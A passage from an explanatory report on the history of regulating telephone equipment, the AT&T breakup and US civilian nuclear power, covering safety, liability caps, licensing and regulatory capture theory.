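In *Hush-a-phone Corporation v. United States of America* (1956), the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit overturned the ruling. The judges found that the cup affected only the two people on the call, and that a caller could muffle the sound just as much with a cupped hand. They held that customers could use their telephones in ways that were "privately beneficial without being publicly detrimental". That is the right test for a claim about network integrity, because it lets two people accept a poor connection on their own call but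 doesn't let them put noise on a stranger's line.

The court also criticised the procedure, which let Bell sell a new device until the FCC stopped it but made a competitor wait for the FCC's permission.

In 1957 AT&T filed a new tariff that still banned devices linking its network to another communications system. Thomas Carter invented the Carterfone, which connected telephone callers to people with mobile radios. An operator placed an ordinary telephone handset in a cradle, and the device passed the conversation to the radio without a direct electrical connection. Dealers and distributors bought about 3,500 of them between 1959 and 1966. AT&T cut off service to customers who used one, and Carter sued.

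The courts sent the dispute to the FCC. AT&T argued that because it was responsible for the telephone system, it needed "absolute control" over the quality, installation and maintenance of every part. It said outside equipment would divide responsibility for making the system work, and that the makers of this equipment would resist network improvements that made their products obsolete.

The worry about divided responsibility has some merit. A customer with a dead line may not know whether the telephone or the network is at fault, and the two companies can blame each other. But most of that inconvenience falls on the person who chose the outside equipment.

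The FCC rejected both arguments in *Use of the Carterfone Device in Message Toll Telephone Service* (1968). AT&T could still improve its network and change its standards, and people whose equipment no longer complied would have to rebuild it or stop using it. The FCC found that the Carterfone did no harm, and it struck down the whole ban instead of exempting only the Carterfone. AT&T could propose a new tariff with technical standards.

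An FCC hearing examiner had also found the Carterfone harmless but wanted to keep a general ban because he feared that other devices would seriously damage the network. The commissioners thought nobody had shown that this risk was substantial. Under the old rule, each inventor had to prove that a device was safe, which could take a long time, as it had in the Hush-A-Phone case.

### What could harm the network

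Bell already had a lot of experience with outside equipment. Temin notes in *Did regulation keep pace with technology?* that the military connected its own equipment at bases without protective devices, and that television networks and independent telephone companies also sent signals into the Bell network. These connections apparently caused no trouble. But experts handled most of them, so they are weaker evidence of what would happen once millions of households could buy a telephone in a shop.

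AT&T's new tariff, in force from January 1969, let customers attach their own equipment through a box that the telephone company supplied, installed and maintained. The box screened out harmful signals, so Bell didn't have to inspect anyone's equipment. The idea was sensible, but AT&T charged for the box, so a customer who bought a telephone from a competitor also had to pay rent to Bell. According to Temin, the AT&T committee that chose to charge did not seem to consider how the charge would look in an antitrust case.

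The FCC asked the National Academy of Sciences to find out what the real dangers were. The Academy's fifteen-member panel included executives from AT&T and Bell Laboratories as well as people from computer companies and large telephone users. The National Academy of Sciences' *A Technical Analysis of the Common Carrier/User Interconnections Area* (1970) concluded that uncontrolled connections could do harm in four ways:

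- Dangerous voltages could reach telephone workers, who handled cables with bare hands beside hundreds of working lines.
- Signals that were too strong or at the wrong frequencies could overload shared equipment or leak into other calls.
- Poorly balanced equipment could cause interference and loss of privacy on neighbouring pairs of wires.
- Bad dialling signals could produce wrong numbers and wrong bills.

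The panel thought computer data was a more serious problem than speech, because data users have an incentive to exceed the power limit to reduce errors. So Bell was right that one customer's equipment could hurt another customer's service.

But Bell was wrong that only a single supplier could prevent this. The panel found two acceptable methods, which the FCC could use separately or together. One was Bell's protective boxes, although some existing ones were complicated and only marginally effective, and could make calls worse. The other was published standards with enforced certification. The National Academy of Sciences judged that people with ordinary technical skills could understand and apply such standards.

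The panel did not trust manufacturers to certify their own products, since substandard equipment would inevitably reach the market. It also wanted certified installers and regular inspections, and warned that written standards alone would not protect the network. It thought certification need not slow Bell's own innovation much and would give everyone else more freedom to innovate.

State regulators tried to show that customers' equipment was already causing problems. *The FCC, Jurisdictional Disputes and Direct Connection of CPE*, from History of Computer Communications, recounts that they studied 1,523 problem cases and announced in April 1973 that customers' equipment had harmed service. Five weeks later the FCC reported that the data showed no statistically meaningful difference between customers' equipment and the telephone companies' own. Counting problems with customers' equipment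 can't show that it was riskier unless someone also counts problems with Bell's equipment.

The danger was real, however. The FCC took up the case of a telephone answering machine that ran on four batteries, assuming that four batteries couldn't hurt anything, but the design had a flaw that could cause harm in some circumstances. The manufacturer agreed to build protective circuitry from AT&T into every machine, which removed the danger without a separate box.

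### Registration in place of Bell's permission

In October 1975 the FCC decided that customers could connect equipment directly if it met federal technical standards. The original programme was 112 pages long. A manufacturer registered each model once, and telephone companies then had to let anyone plug it in. Bell's own telephones had to meet the same standards. Customers could still connect unregistered equipment through a protective box.

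The standards protected workers, telephone company equipment, billing and other people's calls, but did not guarantee that a telephone worked well for its owner. A cheap telephone with terrible sound could pass, which is consistent with the Hush-A-Phone ruling.

Telephone companies and state commissions challenged the programme, but the federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit upheld it in *North Carolina Utilities Commission v. Federal Communications Commission* (1977). Much of the dispute was about money. Bell first estimated that including its own equipment would cost $300 million in the first year, then cut the estimate to $94 million after the FCC changed the programme. State regulators predicted that freer connection would cost consumers $360 million to $740 million a year by 1980, because competition would take away revenue that had kept household rates down.

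The majority replied that customers had been free to buy outside equipment since 1969, with little apparent loss to the telephone companies. Judge Widener, dissenting, pointed out that few people would buy a telephone if they also had to rent a box for it. He was right that the earlier figures were weak evidence of what open competition would do. But his objection concerned who would pay for household service, and was no reason to think that a registered telephone would damage the network. The majority also noted that regulators could raise the money for household service from services that still had no competitors.

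The FCC's *2000 Biennial Regulatory Review of Part 68 of the Commission's Rules* (2000) describes a competitive market with many suppliers, very low prices and new products such as computer modems. It also acknowledges how much the first standards owed to the monopoly. Few people outside the telephone companies had understood how equipment and network interacted, so the FCC based its rules largely on the companies' internal standards. Bell had spent decades learning what its network could tolerate, and regulators could simply publish much of what it had learned.

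The FCC often couldn't revise federal standards fast enough to keep up with new technology and had to grant waivers. In late 2000, according to the Federal Register's *2000 biennial regulatory review of adopting technical criteria and approving terminal equipment* (2001), it chose two industry bodies to sponsor a council that would publish the technical criteria instead. The FCC had also proposed letting manufacturers certify their own equipment, thirty years after the Academy's panel had rejected the idea. By then there were independent laboratories, experienced manufacturers and a long record of registered equipment.

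The telephone standard worked under fairly favourable conditions. Engineers could measure the dangerous signals where a device connected to the network. One bad telephone could usually do only limited damage, and the company could disconnect it.

### Rival long-distance lines and the 1984 breakup

Network integrity was a weaker argument against rival long-distance lines. In 1963 a small company, Microwave Communications, Inc. (MCI), asked the FCC for permission to build a private microwave link between St Louis and Chicago. AT&T objected mainly that MCI was "cream-skimming", or taking a cheap, profitable route while Bell supported an expensive national network.

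The FCC approved MCI's link by four votes to three in 1969. Temin thinks the commissioners mistook a dispute over prices for one about new technology, since AT&T had long used microwave radio itself. MCI saved money partly through cheaper construction, arguing, for example, that its rural stations didn't need toilets. By mid-1970 the FCC had nearly 2,000 requests to build similar systems. The commission predicted that competition would threaten only 3 percent of Bell's revenue, but MCI soon moved into ordinary long-distance calls.

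In 1974 the Justice Department sued to break up AT&T, partly over how it treated competitors that needed to connect to its local networks. The two sides settled in 1982, and on 1 January 1984 AT&T gave up its local companies, which became seven regional groups. AT&T kept its long-distance service, Western Electric and most of Bell Laboratories. The local companies stayed monopolies but had to give every long-distance carrier connections as good as AT&T's.

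The settlement separated the local wires from services that several companies could provide, much as some states later separated electric wires from power stations. The industry did not stay fragmented. Later mergers put much of the old AT&T back together, as Brookings' *Governing the AI transition* (2026) observes.

### What the monopoly invented and delayed

Telephone service became nearly universal under the Bell monopoly. About 35 percent of American households had a telephone in 1920 and about 90 percent in 1970, though rising incomes account for some of that growth. Bell Laboratories produced the transistor in 1947, Claude Shannon's theory of information in 1948 and the first practical solar cell in 1954. Bell could recover much of the cost of such long-term research through regulated telephone rates, whereas a competitive firm would have had trouble justifying it to shareholders.

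Bell could also decide which inventions customers would get. The historian Mark Clark found that a Bell Laboratories engineer had built a working answering machine by the mid-1930s. AT&T kept it off the market, largely because managers feared that people would use the telephone less if their calls might be recorded, which would have reduced Bell's revenue but not harmed the network.

A 1956 settlement provides better evidence about what the monopoly held back. The Justice Department had sued in 1949 to separate Western Electric from AT&T. Under the settlement, or *consent decree*, AT&T kept Western Electric but had to stay out of unregulated businesses and license all of its nearly 8,000 existing patents without royalties.

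*How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) compared later inventions that built on Bell's patents with those that built on similar patents from other companies. The decree increased this follow-on innovation by 17 percent, mainly because of young and small companies. In the published version, Watzinger and colleagues (2020) report that the increase lasted but occurred only outside telecommunications.

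One would expect this if Bell's control of the market mattered more than its patents. A small firm could use the transistor patents to make a hearing aid and sell it to anyone, but it couldn't sell a better telephone to Bell's customers, because the tariff banned outside equipment. Bell itself bought mostly from Western Electric. The study can't separate the effect of the ban from that of Bell's purchasing, but both were part of Bell's control of the market.

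The 1984 breakup went further, and Martin Watzinger and Monika Schnitzer later estimated that it increased American patenting in telecommunications by about 19 percent, driven by companies outside the Bell System. But patent counts are a poor measure of importance, and many minor patents may be worth less than a single invention like the transistor. Commentators on artificial intelligence still draw opposite lessons from this history. Brookings' *Happy anniversary, Alexander Graham Bell. What have we learned in 150 years?* (2026) praises the opening of Bell's patents and network, while Jamison's *On AI's 70th Birthday, A Warning About Excessive Regulation* (2026) stresses how little regulators in 1956 could foresee.

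### Outages after the breakup

On 15 January 1990, AT&T's long-distance network failed for about nine hours, and roughly half the calls on it did not go through. A switch in New York detected a minor fault and briefly shut down to reset itself. When it recovered, it resumed sending calls to neighbouring switches, which updated their records to show that it was working. Because of an error in software AT&T had installed in December, a neighbouring switch also reset if a second call arrived within about a hundredth of a second, during that update. Its recovery then triggered the same fault in others, and the resets spread through AT&T's 114 long-distance switches.

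Competition doesn't explain this failure well. AT&T had designed the switches, written the software and run the whole long-distance network, the arrangement it had defended as safe. Because all the switches ran the same program, one mistake could affect all of them. Some customers got through by dialling a code for MCI or Sprint, which they couldn't have done under the monopoly. Competition may have made AT&T rush its new software, but a monopoly can also miss a rare timing error.

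Several failures in the summer of 1991 fit Bell's old argument better. Local service broke down for millions of people in and around Washington, Los Angeles, San Francisco and Pittsburgh. The regional companies had bought call-routing equipment from DSC Communications, an outside supplier. DSC had changed a few lines of its software without repeating the full set of tests. Before the breakup, the companies would probably have bought such equipment from Western Electric. But AT&T's own software had failed the year before, so buying from within the company did not guarantee reliability. A requirement to repeat the tests after every change would help prevent failures with either supplier.

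That September, an AT&T switching centre in Manhattan lost power. AT&T had switched the building to its own generators to relieve the local electric utility on a hot day, and part of the power equipment failed. Nobody responded to the alarms, so the centre ran on batteries until they were empty about six hours later. The failure disrupted air traffic at all three of New York's main airports.

In 1992 the FCC began requiring companies to report outages that affected at least 50,000 customers for 30 minutes or more, and it soon lowered the threshold to 30,000 customers. Richard Kuhn of the National Institute of Standards and Technology used two years of these reports in *Sources of Failure in the Public Switched Telephone Network* (1997). He measured each outage in customer-minutes, the number of customers affected multiplied by its length in minutes.

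About half of the outages were caused by human error, either by telephone company staff or by others, such as construction crews who cut cables. Overloads were rare but so large that they caused 44 percent of the lost customer-minutes, while software errors caused only 2 percent. The period Kuhn studied began after the failures of 1990 and 1991, and one more failure of that size could have greatly changed the software figure. Still, most of the causes he found would also exist under a monopoly.

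Kuhn put the network's availability above 99.999 percent, which allows about five minutes of lost service per customer a year. Bell had designed its electronic switches to be out of service for no more than two hours in forty years, or three minutes a year. Bell's figure is a design target for a single switch, while Kuhn's is a measurement across the whole network that leaves out small outages. The FCC had no comparable reports from the monopoly years, so nobody can tell from these figures whether the breakup made telephone service more or less reliable.

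The monopoly had serious failures. In 1969 and 1970, Bell's New York company had underestimated demand and could not keep up with it, and many customers waited for a dial tone or lost service. In February 1975, a fire in one of its Manhattan switching centres cut off about 170,000 telephones, and the Bell System needed around three weeks to restore them, even with workers and equipment from across the country.

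## Early civilian nuclear power: state monopoly, promotion and capped liability

Uranium and plutonium can be used in power stations or in bombs, and in 1946 Congress was mainly concerned with bombs. The Atomic Energy Act of that year gave the government a monopoly on fissionable material. According to an official history, *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010), the Act mentioned peaceful uses only in passing and stressed secrecy and weapons production.

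The monopoly covered knowledge as well as material. American companies couldn't own a power reactor or see much of the technical data they would have needed to design one, so they couldn't race each other into the business.

### Why Congress let companies in

Secrecy lost much of its value once other countries had the technology. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949 and a hydrogen device in 1953, and Britain was making fast progress on power reactors. In 1953 Thomas Murray, one of the five members of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), spoke of a "nuclear power race" and warned that countries short of energy would move towards the Soviet Union if it won the race. The United States had no urgent need for the electricity, so its main reason for ending the monopoly was the Cold War, which had earlier justified keeping it.

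The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private companies own and run reactors under licence and gave them access to much of the data, though the government still owned the fuel. It also required the AEC to keep making weapons, promote commercial nuclear power and protect the public from its hazards.

A domestic dispute over who should build the first plants also hurried the AEC. Its chairman, Lewis Strauss, wanted private utilities to build them. The Democrats who led the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which supervised the AEC for Congress, wanted the government to build more of them itself. In 1956 two of these Democrats, Chet Holifield and Albert Gore, proposed that the AEC build six pilot plants of different designs to advance the technology "at the maximum possible rate". Their bill narrowly failed, but Congress might still give the work to the government if private companies were slow,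 so the AEC badly needed to show that those companies were building reactors.

The state monopoly kept firms from competing, but pressure for speed still came from foreign governments and supporters of public power.

### Subsidies and captive customers

Utilities were interested in reactors but cautious, because nuclear plants would cost more than coal plants and many engineering questions were still open. In January 1955 the AEC offered to do research for them in its laboratories, pay fixed sums towards their own research and waive its charges for fuel for seven years. The companies would pay for construction and the other running costs. By August, five companies or groups had announced plans, two of them without federal help.

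Most of the buyers were also regulated monopolies, which could normally charge their captive customers for a new plant and earn a return on it. A company selling power in an open market would have had to absorb the loss if its reactor proved a bad purchase. Reactor makers had no such protection and competed hard for these buyers.

### Capped liability

The utilities' largest remaining worry was a catastrophic accident. Private insurers offered up to $60 million of cover per reactor, far more than any other industry could get, but claims from a bad accident could easily exceed it. General Electric told the Joint Committee in 1957 that without a government scheme it would stop work on the Dresden plant in Illinois. Consolidated Edison said it would finish its Indian Point plant near New York City but not load the fuel.

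The Price–Anderson Act became law on 2 September 1957. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* describes it as encouraging private investment by capping each plant owner's liability. The government promised $500 million on top of private insurance. Senator Clinton Anderson chose that figure rather arbitrarily, because nobody could reliably estimate the damage from an accident and he didn't want to give the industry a "blank check".

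Congress later replaced the government's money with a pool that the industry pays into after an accident. According to the Congressional Research Service, once claims exceed the first layer, the owners of all large reactors share the excess equally, up to a limit.

| | 1957 | Since 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| First layer | $60 million of private insurance per reactor | $500 million of private insurance per site |
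| Second layer | $500 million from the government | About $158 million per large reactor, from all owners |
| Total | $560 million | About $15.5 billion with 95 reactors |
| Damage above the total | Congress could vote more money | Congress would have to approve more money |

A possible 5 percent surcharge on the second layer brings the current total to more than $16 billion. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) gives a payment limit of $24.7 million per reactor a year, so the pool would collect about $2.3 billion a year, and victims could wait more than six years for it to pay out in full. The law doesn't specify where money above the total would come from.

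The required cover was once much lower. *Preparing for the Improbable* (Dubin and Rothwell, 1987) put it at about $660 million. After thirty years of inflation, that was worth well under half of the original $560 million in real terms.

Critics say that a plant owner who would pay for only a small part of the damage from an accident has too little reason to prevent one. Suppose a safety upgrade costs $10 million a year and lowers the yearly chance of a severe accident from 3 in 10,000 to 1 in 10,000. The accident would do $100 billion of harm to the public and destroy a plant worth $5 billion. The upgrade would prevent $21 million of expected losses a year, so it is worth buying. But the owner would lose only the plant and a $158 million assessment. The upgrade would save the owner about $1 million a year on average, so the owner wouldn't buy it voluntarily.

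Even without the cap, shareholders wouldn't pay $10 million for the upgrade. If the company is worth $20 billion, that is the most they can lose, and the upgrade saves them only $4 million a year. In this example, the cap weakens their incentive to buy the upgrade, but the option of bankruptcy weakens that incentive much more, and only a safety rule would get the upgrade installed.

Plant owners have spent heavily on safety under the liability cap. Lochbaum (2014), in *Price-Anderson and Nuclear Safety Good Buys (or Good Byes?)*, recalls that the owner of the Susquehanna plant in Pennsylvania paid about $100 million for a fifth emergency diesel generator around 1990. The owner was then a regulated utility and could expect to earn a return on the generator, so its spending is weak evidence about the effect of liability.

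Under the pool, a careful company pays the same assessment as the company whose reactor failed. This weakens the penalty for carelessness, but it gives every owner a financial reason to care how the others run their plants. Congress has kept the arrangement, extending the Act in 2024 from the end of 2025 to the end of 2065, according to Morgan Lewis' *Congress Gives 40-Year Extension for Price-Anderson Nuclear Liability Framework* (2024).

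### The Fermi 1 permit

The AEC had to decide whether reactors were safe while Congress pressed it to get them built. AEC commissioner Willard Libby said in 1955 that the "great hazard" was that "unnecessary regulation" would end the new technology before it could develop.

In January 1956 a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison applied to build a Michigan reactor later known as Fermi 1. It was a fast breeder, meant to produce more fissionable material than it uses, and engineers had much less experience with that design than with water-cooled reactors. The site was about 35 miles from the centre of Detroit and 30 miles from the centre of Toledo, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *Power Reactor Development Co. v. Electricians* (1961).

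The AEC's panel of outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, said it had "insufficient information" to be sure that the reactor could run there without endangering the public. It also doubted that the company could answer its questions on schedule. The AEC's staff was more optimistic because the company had promised to run tests. While the staff was still reviewing the application, Strauss told a congressional hearing that he planned to attend the groundbreaking on 8 August.

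On 2 August the AEC approved the permit by three votes to one, adding the word "conditional". Harold Vance, who voted for it, admitted that the agency would not ordinarily issue a permit before it was satisfied about safety. But waiting, he said, "might delay a very important program". The AEC refused to show the committee's report to Michigan's governor, and offered it to the Joint Committee only if it would keep the report secret.

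Senator Anderson responded in the bill that became the Price–Anderson Act. The bill gave the advisory committee a basis in law, made its reports on licence applications public and required a public hearing on every reactor application. The AEC disliked all three changes but didn't fight them because it wanted the liability scheme.

Several unions also challenged the permit, arguing that the reactor would endanger their members. *Atomic Energy Law*, a note in the Michigan Law Review, recounts that the AEC upheld its decision in 1959 and that the federal appeals court in Washington then set the permit aside. In June 1961 the Supreme Court reversed the appeals court seven to two, holding that the AEC could let construction begin and postpone its final safety finding until the company asked to operate the reactor.

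Justice William Douglas, in a dissent that Hugo Black joined, thought the law required the AEC to settle the safety question first. He pointed out that once a company had spent millions on a reactor, the momentum would favour the applicant and not the public. This is a strong objection, because although conditional approval saves time by letting research continue during construction, it makes a later refusal very expensive.

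Fermi 1 started up in 1963. In October 1966 a piece of zirconium came loose inside it and blocked the flow of sodium coolant, and some of the fuel in two assemblies melted. The accident hurt nobody and did not release dangerous amounts of radiation outside the plant. The loose piece came from a part that the designers had added late as a safety measure. So the advisory committee had been right that too little was known about the design, though it hadn't predicted this fault. The reactor restarted in 1970 and closed in 1972.

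### Larger reactors and the emergency-cooling hearings

In 1963 General Electric offered to build the entire 515-megawatt Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey for a fixed $66 million. The company expected to lose money but hoped to create a market. Westinghouse made similar offers, and the two companies lost hundreds of millions of dollars before they stopped. The price war did create a market, and utilities ordered four reactors in 1965, 20 in 1966 and 31 in 1967.

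The new reactors were also far bigger. Before Oyster Creek began operating in 1969, the AEC issued construction permits for 38 larger units, 28 of them between 800 and 1,100 megawatts. Operating experience was limited to reactors of about 200 megawatts or less. Utilities had scaled up coal plants in the same way, with disappointing results by the late 1960s.

The AEC's inspectors and reviewers couldn't keep up. Between 1965 and 1970, their caseload grew by about 600 percent while their number grew by about 50 percent, so the caseload per person more than quadrupled. The average construction permit review went from about a year to more than 18 months, and utilities complained bitterly about the delays.

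Larger reactors created a new danger. A reactor's fuel keeps producing heat after shutdown, so it can melt if the cooling water escapes. Experts had trusted the containment building, the heavy structure around the reactor, to hold in the radioactivity even then. But larger reactors produced more of this heat, and manufacturers hadn't enlarged their containment buildings to match. In 1967, an AEC task force concluded that a melted core could break through the containment if the emergency cooling system failed. Public safety now depended heavily on emergency cooling systems, which hardly anyone had tested.

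The AEC was building a test reactor for this purpose in Idaho, but it moved money from the project to fast breeder reactors. In small preliminary experiments in late 1970 and early 1971, researchers heated a model core nine inches long, let the water escape through a break and injected emergency coolant. Steam pressure kept about 90 percent of the coolant from reaching the core, and it flowed out through the same break. The result showed that the methods for predicting how real systems would behave were unreliable, though not that those systems would fail, because the model differed from a real reactor in many ways.

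The AEC tried to keep the results secret, even from the Joint Committee, because it feared delays to licences and damage to its breeder programme. In June 1971 it announced interim standards for emergency cooling, which forced some plants to run at lower power. By then the results had become known, and critics called for a halt to licensing. The AEC agreed to public hearings, which began in 1972 and took 135 days over a year and a half. The hearings led to small but important changes in the standards and revealed that the AEC's experts disagreed with one another.

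Rivalry between manufacturers contributed to this problem, since cheap fixed-price contracts helped bring in orders faster than anyone could learn from finished plants. But the AEC decided how large a reactor it would license and how many people would review it. It could have refused to approve 1,000-megawatt units until smaller ones had run for some years, whatever price General Electric offered.

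After the Fermi 1 permit, the Joint Committee's staff had considered separate agencies for promotion and safety, but thought it would be too hard to recruit experts for a purely regulatory body. By the 1970s the emergency-cooling dispute and others had badly damaged the AEC's credibility. President Nixon wanted a separate licensing agency to get plants approved faster after the Arab oil embargo. Congress split the AEC in 1974. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over safety in January 1975, and development of nuclear power went to an agency that became part of the Department of Energy in 1977.

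### Three Mile Island and inspection by other utilities

Two months after the NRC opened, a technician at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama accidentally set fire to electrical cables while using a candle to look for air leaks. The fire burned for more than seven hours and nearly disabled one reactor's safety equipment. The plant belonged to the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal utility with no shareholders.

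On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, and cooling water escaped from one of its two reactors. The emergency cooling system started as designed, but the operators, misled by their instruments, reduced its flow to a trickle, and about half the core melted. The containment held, so very little radioactivity escaped, but about 144,000 people left the area. The AEC and the industry had concentrated on the risk of a large pipe suddenly breaking, and had paid much less attention to small faults that confused operators could make worse.

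Similar malfunctions had already occurred at other plants, but nobody had collected the reports and passed on the lesson. Most reactor owners, including Three Mile Island's, were regulated monopolies and so had little commercial reason to keep such information from each other, but they still hadn't shared it well.

The NRC demanded better training for operators and stationed at least two inspectors at each site. In 1979 the utilities set up their own body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the political scientist Joseph Rees studied in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). INPO sends teams to examine how a plant trains its people, maintains its equipment and learns from mistakes. The teams include experienced staff from other utilities, who can judge habits that no federal rule covers. INPO grades each plant and keeps its reports confidential, but the chief executives see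 how their plants compare, which embarrasses those at the bottom. The industry's mutual insurer requires membership and has used the grades in setting premiums.

The title of Rees's book, *Hostages of Each Other*, refers to the companies' shared reputation. After Three Mile Island, one survey found for the first time that more people opposed building new plants than supported it. A second meltdown at any company's plant might have closed every company's plants, and each company would also have owed its share of the Price–Anderson pool.

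Peer pressure had limits. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without getting its owner to fix the problems. In 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then pressed the owner's board for new management, and the company's top executives left. The case supports Rees's view that the NRC's power to close a plant was an essential part of how INPO worked.

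Utilities may have cooperated only because they didn't compete. In the 1980s most had exclusive territories, so a company that helped another avoid a shutdown lost no customers, and it could usually recover the cost of the help through its rates. Competition would change these incentives, though perhaps not by much. If a rival's shutdown raised the market price by $1 per megawatt-hour for a day, the owner of a 1,000-megawatt reactor would gain $24,000, far less than a $158 million assessment after a rival's accident. On these figures, a competitor would still have good reason to share what it knows about safety.

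### Reactors under competitive owners

Beginning in the late 1990s, as part of electricity restructuring, regulated utilities sold almost half of the 103 US reactors to independent companies that sold power at market prices. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety, while others expected them to manage the reactors better.

The sales changed how much a day of lost output cost a plant's owner. Benson (2019), in *Unbundling the Atom*, points out that rate-of-return regulation does little to reward a utility for running its plants efficiently. An independent owner, however, depends on selling electricity for its revenue. At $40 per megawatt-hour, a 1,000-megawatt reactor that shuts down for a day loses $960,000 of revenue and saves very little, since nuclear fuel is cheap.

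In *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency*, Davis and Wolfram (2012) used 40 years of records from individual reactors to compare output before and after the sales. They found that deregulation and consolidation were associated with a 10 percent increase in operating performance, mostly because reactors spent less time shut down. In an earlier version (2011), they valued the extra output at about $2.5 billion a year.

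Shorter shutdowns could be good or bad for safety, because reactors undergo much of their maintenance while they are off. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, therefore looked at safety directly, through measures such as unplanned shutdowns, fires and workers' radiation exposure. She used *difference-in-differences*, which compares the change at reactors that were sold with the change at those that weren't. For example, if unplanned shutdowns fell from 1.0 to 0.6 a year at the sold reactors and from 1.0 to 0.8 at the others, the estimated effect of the sales would be a reduction of 0.2 a year. This excludes improvements that happened at all reactors, such as those due to new NRC rules.

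Hausman found that safety improved after the sales, while generation increased. In a summary for general readers, *Despite previous worries, evidence suggests that nuclear safety is no worse* (2014), she writes more cautiously that safety did not get worse and may have improved. Her explanation is that an incident can shut a plant down, which is expensive for managers who sell into a competitive market.

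This is some of the best evidence on whether competition makes a dangerous industry less safe, because half the industry changed and the other half provides the comparison. The comparison is imperfect, though, because utilities didn't choose which reactors to sell at random, and a poorly run plant has more room to improve. The sales also concentrated reactors in a few large companies, three of which came to control a third of the country's nuclear capacity. Some of the gain may therefore have come from experienced operators taking over more plants, which is an effect of consolidation rather than competition.

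Most importantly, this method cannot measure the risk of a meltdown. Fifty reactors running for ten years provide 500 reactor-years. If the chance of a severe accident is 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, researchers should expect 0.05 accidents, or 0.1 if competition doubled the risk. They would very likely see none in either case. Hausman's measures capture the fairly frequent, costly incidents that a competitive owner has most reason to prevent. A precaution that matters only in a rare catastrophe saves the owner much less, as the Price–Anderson example shows.

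The owners in these results also remained under full safety regulation. NRC inspectors stayed at every site, and INPO kept inspecting plants whose owners now competed with each other. Peer inspection evidently survived competition, but utilities had set it up before competition began, and it might have been harder to start among rivals.

Hausman noted that the reactors were ageing and that some might not be profitable in the long run. Cheap natural gas later contributed to the closure of a dozen reactors, including the undamaged one at Three Mile Island, which its owner now plans to restart. A company can close an unprofitable reactor, which is safer than running it on a reduced maintenance budget.

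### Faster licensing since 2024

Congress and the White House have recently pushed the NRC to license reactors faster. The ADVANCE Act, signed in July 2024, called for greater efficiency, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Energy* (2025). In May 2025 President Trump ordered a complete revision of the agency's rules. According to POWER's *NRC Launches Major Reorganization as Licensing Deadlines and Reform Workload Intensify* (2026), his order set limits of 18 months for decisions on new reactors and 12 months for licence renewals, and enforced them by restricting the fees the NRC can collect.

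Some of the changes affect the safeguards that Anderson won in 1957. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Increased Flexibility in the Mandatory Hearing Process* (2026) loosened the procedure for hearings that the agency must hold even when nobody objects to a licence. For contested cases, the NRC has set time limits of 18, 12 or 6 months, depending on complexity. The Vanguard USA's *NRC sets six-month limit for some contested hearings* (2026) reports that licensing standards stay the same and that earlier hearings often took years.

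The advisory committee that doubted Fermi 1 will also concentrate on "novel or noteworthy" safety issues and stop regularly reviewing the NRC's safety research under a rule published in November 2026, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026). The rule takes effect in February 2027 unless the NRC receives significant objections. A design like Fermi 1 would still count as novel, so the committee would probably review it.

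The separation between promotion and safety has weakened more clearly. Another of Trump's orders lets the Departments of Energy and Defense authorise reactors on federal land without directly involving the NRC, according to NBC Los Angeles' *Trump signs orders to overhaul Nuclear Regulatory Commission, speed reactor deployment*. The Department of Energy inherited the AEC's promotional work, so an agency that promotes nuclear power can again approve reactors. Companies can then reuse test data from these projects when they apply for a commercial licence. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule* quotes the NRC as saying it will still review each application independently.

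In June 2025 the White House dismissed Christopher Hanson, an NRC commissioner whose term ran until 2029. In *Understanding the NRC Independence Debate*, Stein argues that the NRC was never fully independent of the rest of the government, and that this need not be a problem as long as the industry doesn't control the agency.

An independent review also needs staff. The NRC has been losing staff unusually fast, and the White House has proposed cutting nearly 200 more full-time positions. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May 2026 that the agency had lost its "very senior, most experienced folks". In the late 1960s the AEC also had too few reviewers for the many new designs it received, but it could let its reviews run late.

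## Public-interest and capture explanations of these regimes

Officials gave a public reason for each of these regimes, and most of the regimes also protected established firms from rivals. Economists disagree about which fact explains the regimes. According to *public-interest theory*, regulation arises to correct market failures, such as monopoly prices or dangers that buyers can't see. According to *capture theory*, the regulated industry shapes or uses regulation for its own benefit.

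Either theory can explain almost any regulation after the event. They are useful only if they predict different things:

| | Public interest | Capture |
|---|---|---|
| Who asked for regulation | Customers, reformers or safety officials | Established firms |
| Where it came first | Where prices were high or service was dangerous | Where competition had kept prices and profits low |
| Prices and profits afterwards | Fell towards cost | Rose, or fell more slowly than elsewhere |
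| Who resisted its end | The people it protected | The firms it protected |

Destructive competition makes the second and third rows harder to tell apart. A regulator who sincerely wanted to stop ruinous price cuts would start where prices were lowest and raise them. Profits are then better evidence than prices, because a sincere regulator would let profits recover to a normal level but no higher.

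An industry can capture regulation from the start, by getting the law it wanted, or over time, by winning over an agency that was meant to restrain it. The historian Gabriel Kolko made the first claim in the 1960s. Bradley's *Reconsidering Gabriel Kolko* summarises his argument that leading executives had promoted regulation to tame smaller rivals and head off radical, antibusiness movements. Altshuler credits the second claim to political scientists of the 1950s, who found agencies controlled by the companies they were supposed to regulate.

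*Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) quotes at length an 1892 letter often cited as evidence of capture over time. In it, Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law that had created the Interstate Commerce Commission. Olney wrote that the commission's supervision was "almost entirely nominal" and that the older the commission got, the more it would take the railroads' view. If he was right, railroads could have fought the original law and later come to depend on it.

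The two kinds of capture also call for different remedies. New commissioners might reform an agency that has drifted from its purpose, as Alfred Kahn partly did at the Civil Aeronautics Board, but they can do little about a statute that requires them to protect incumbents.

### What an industry wants from the state

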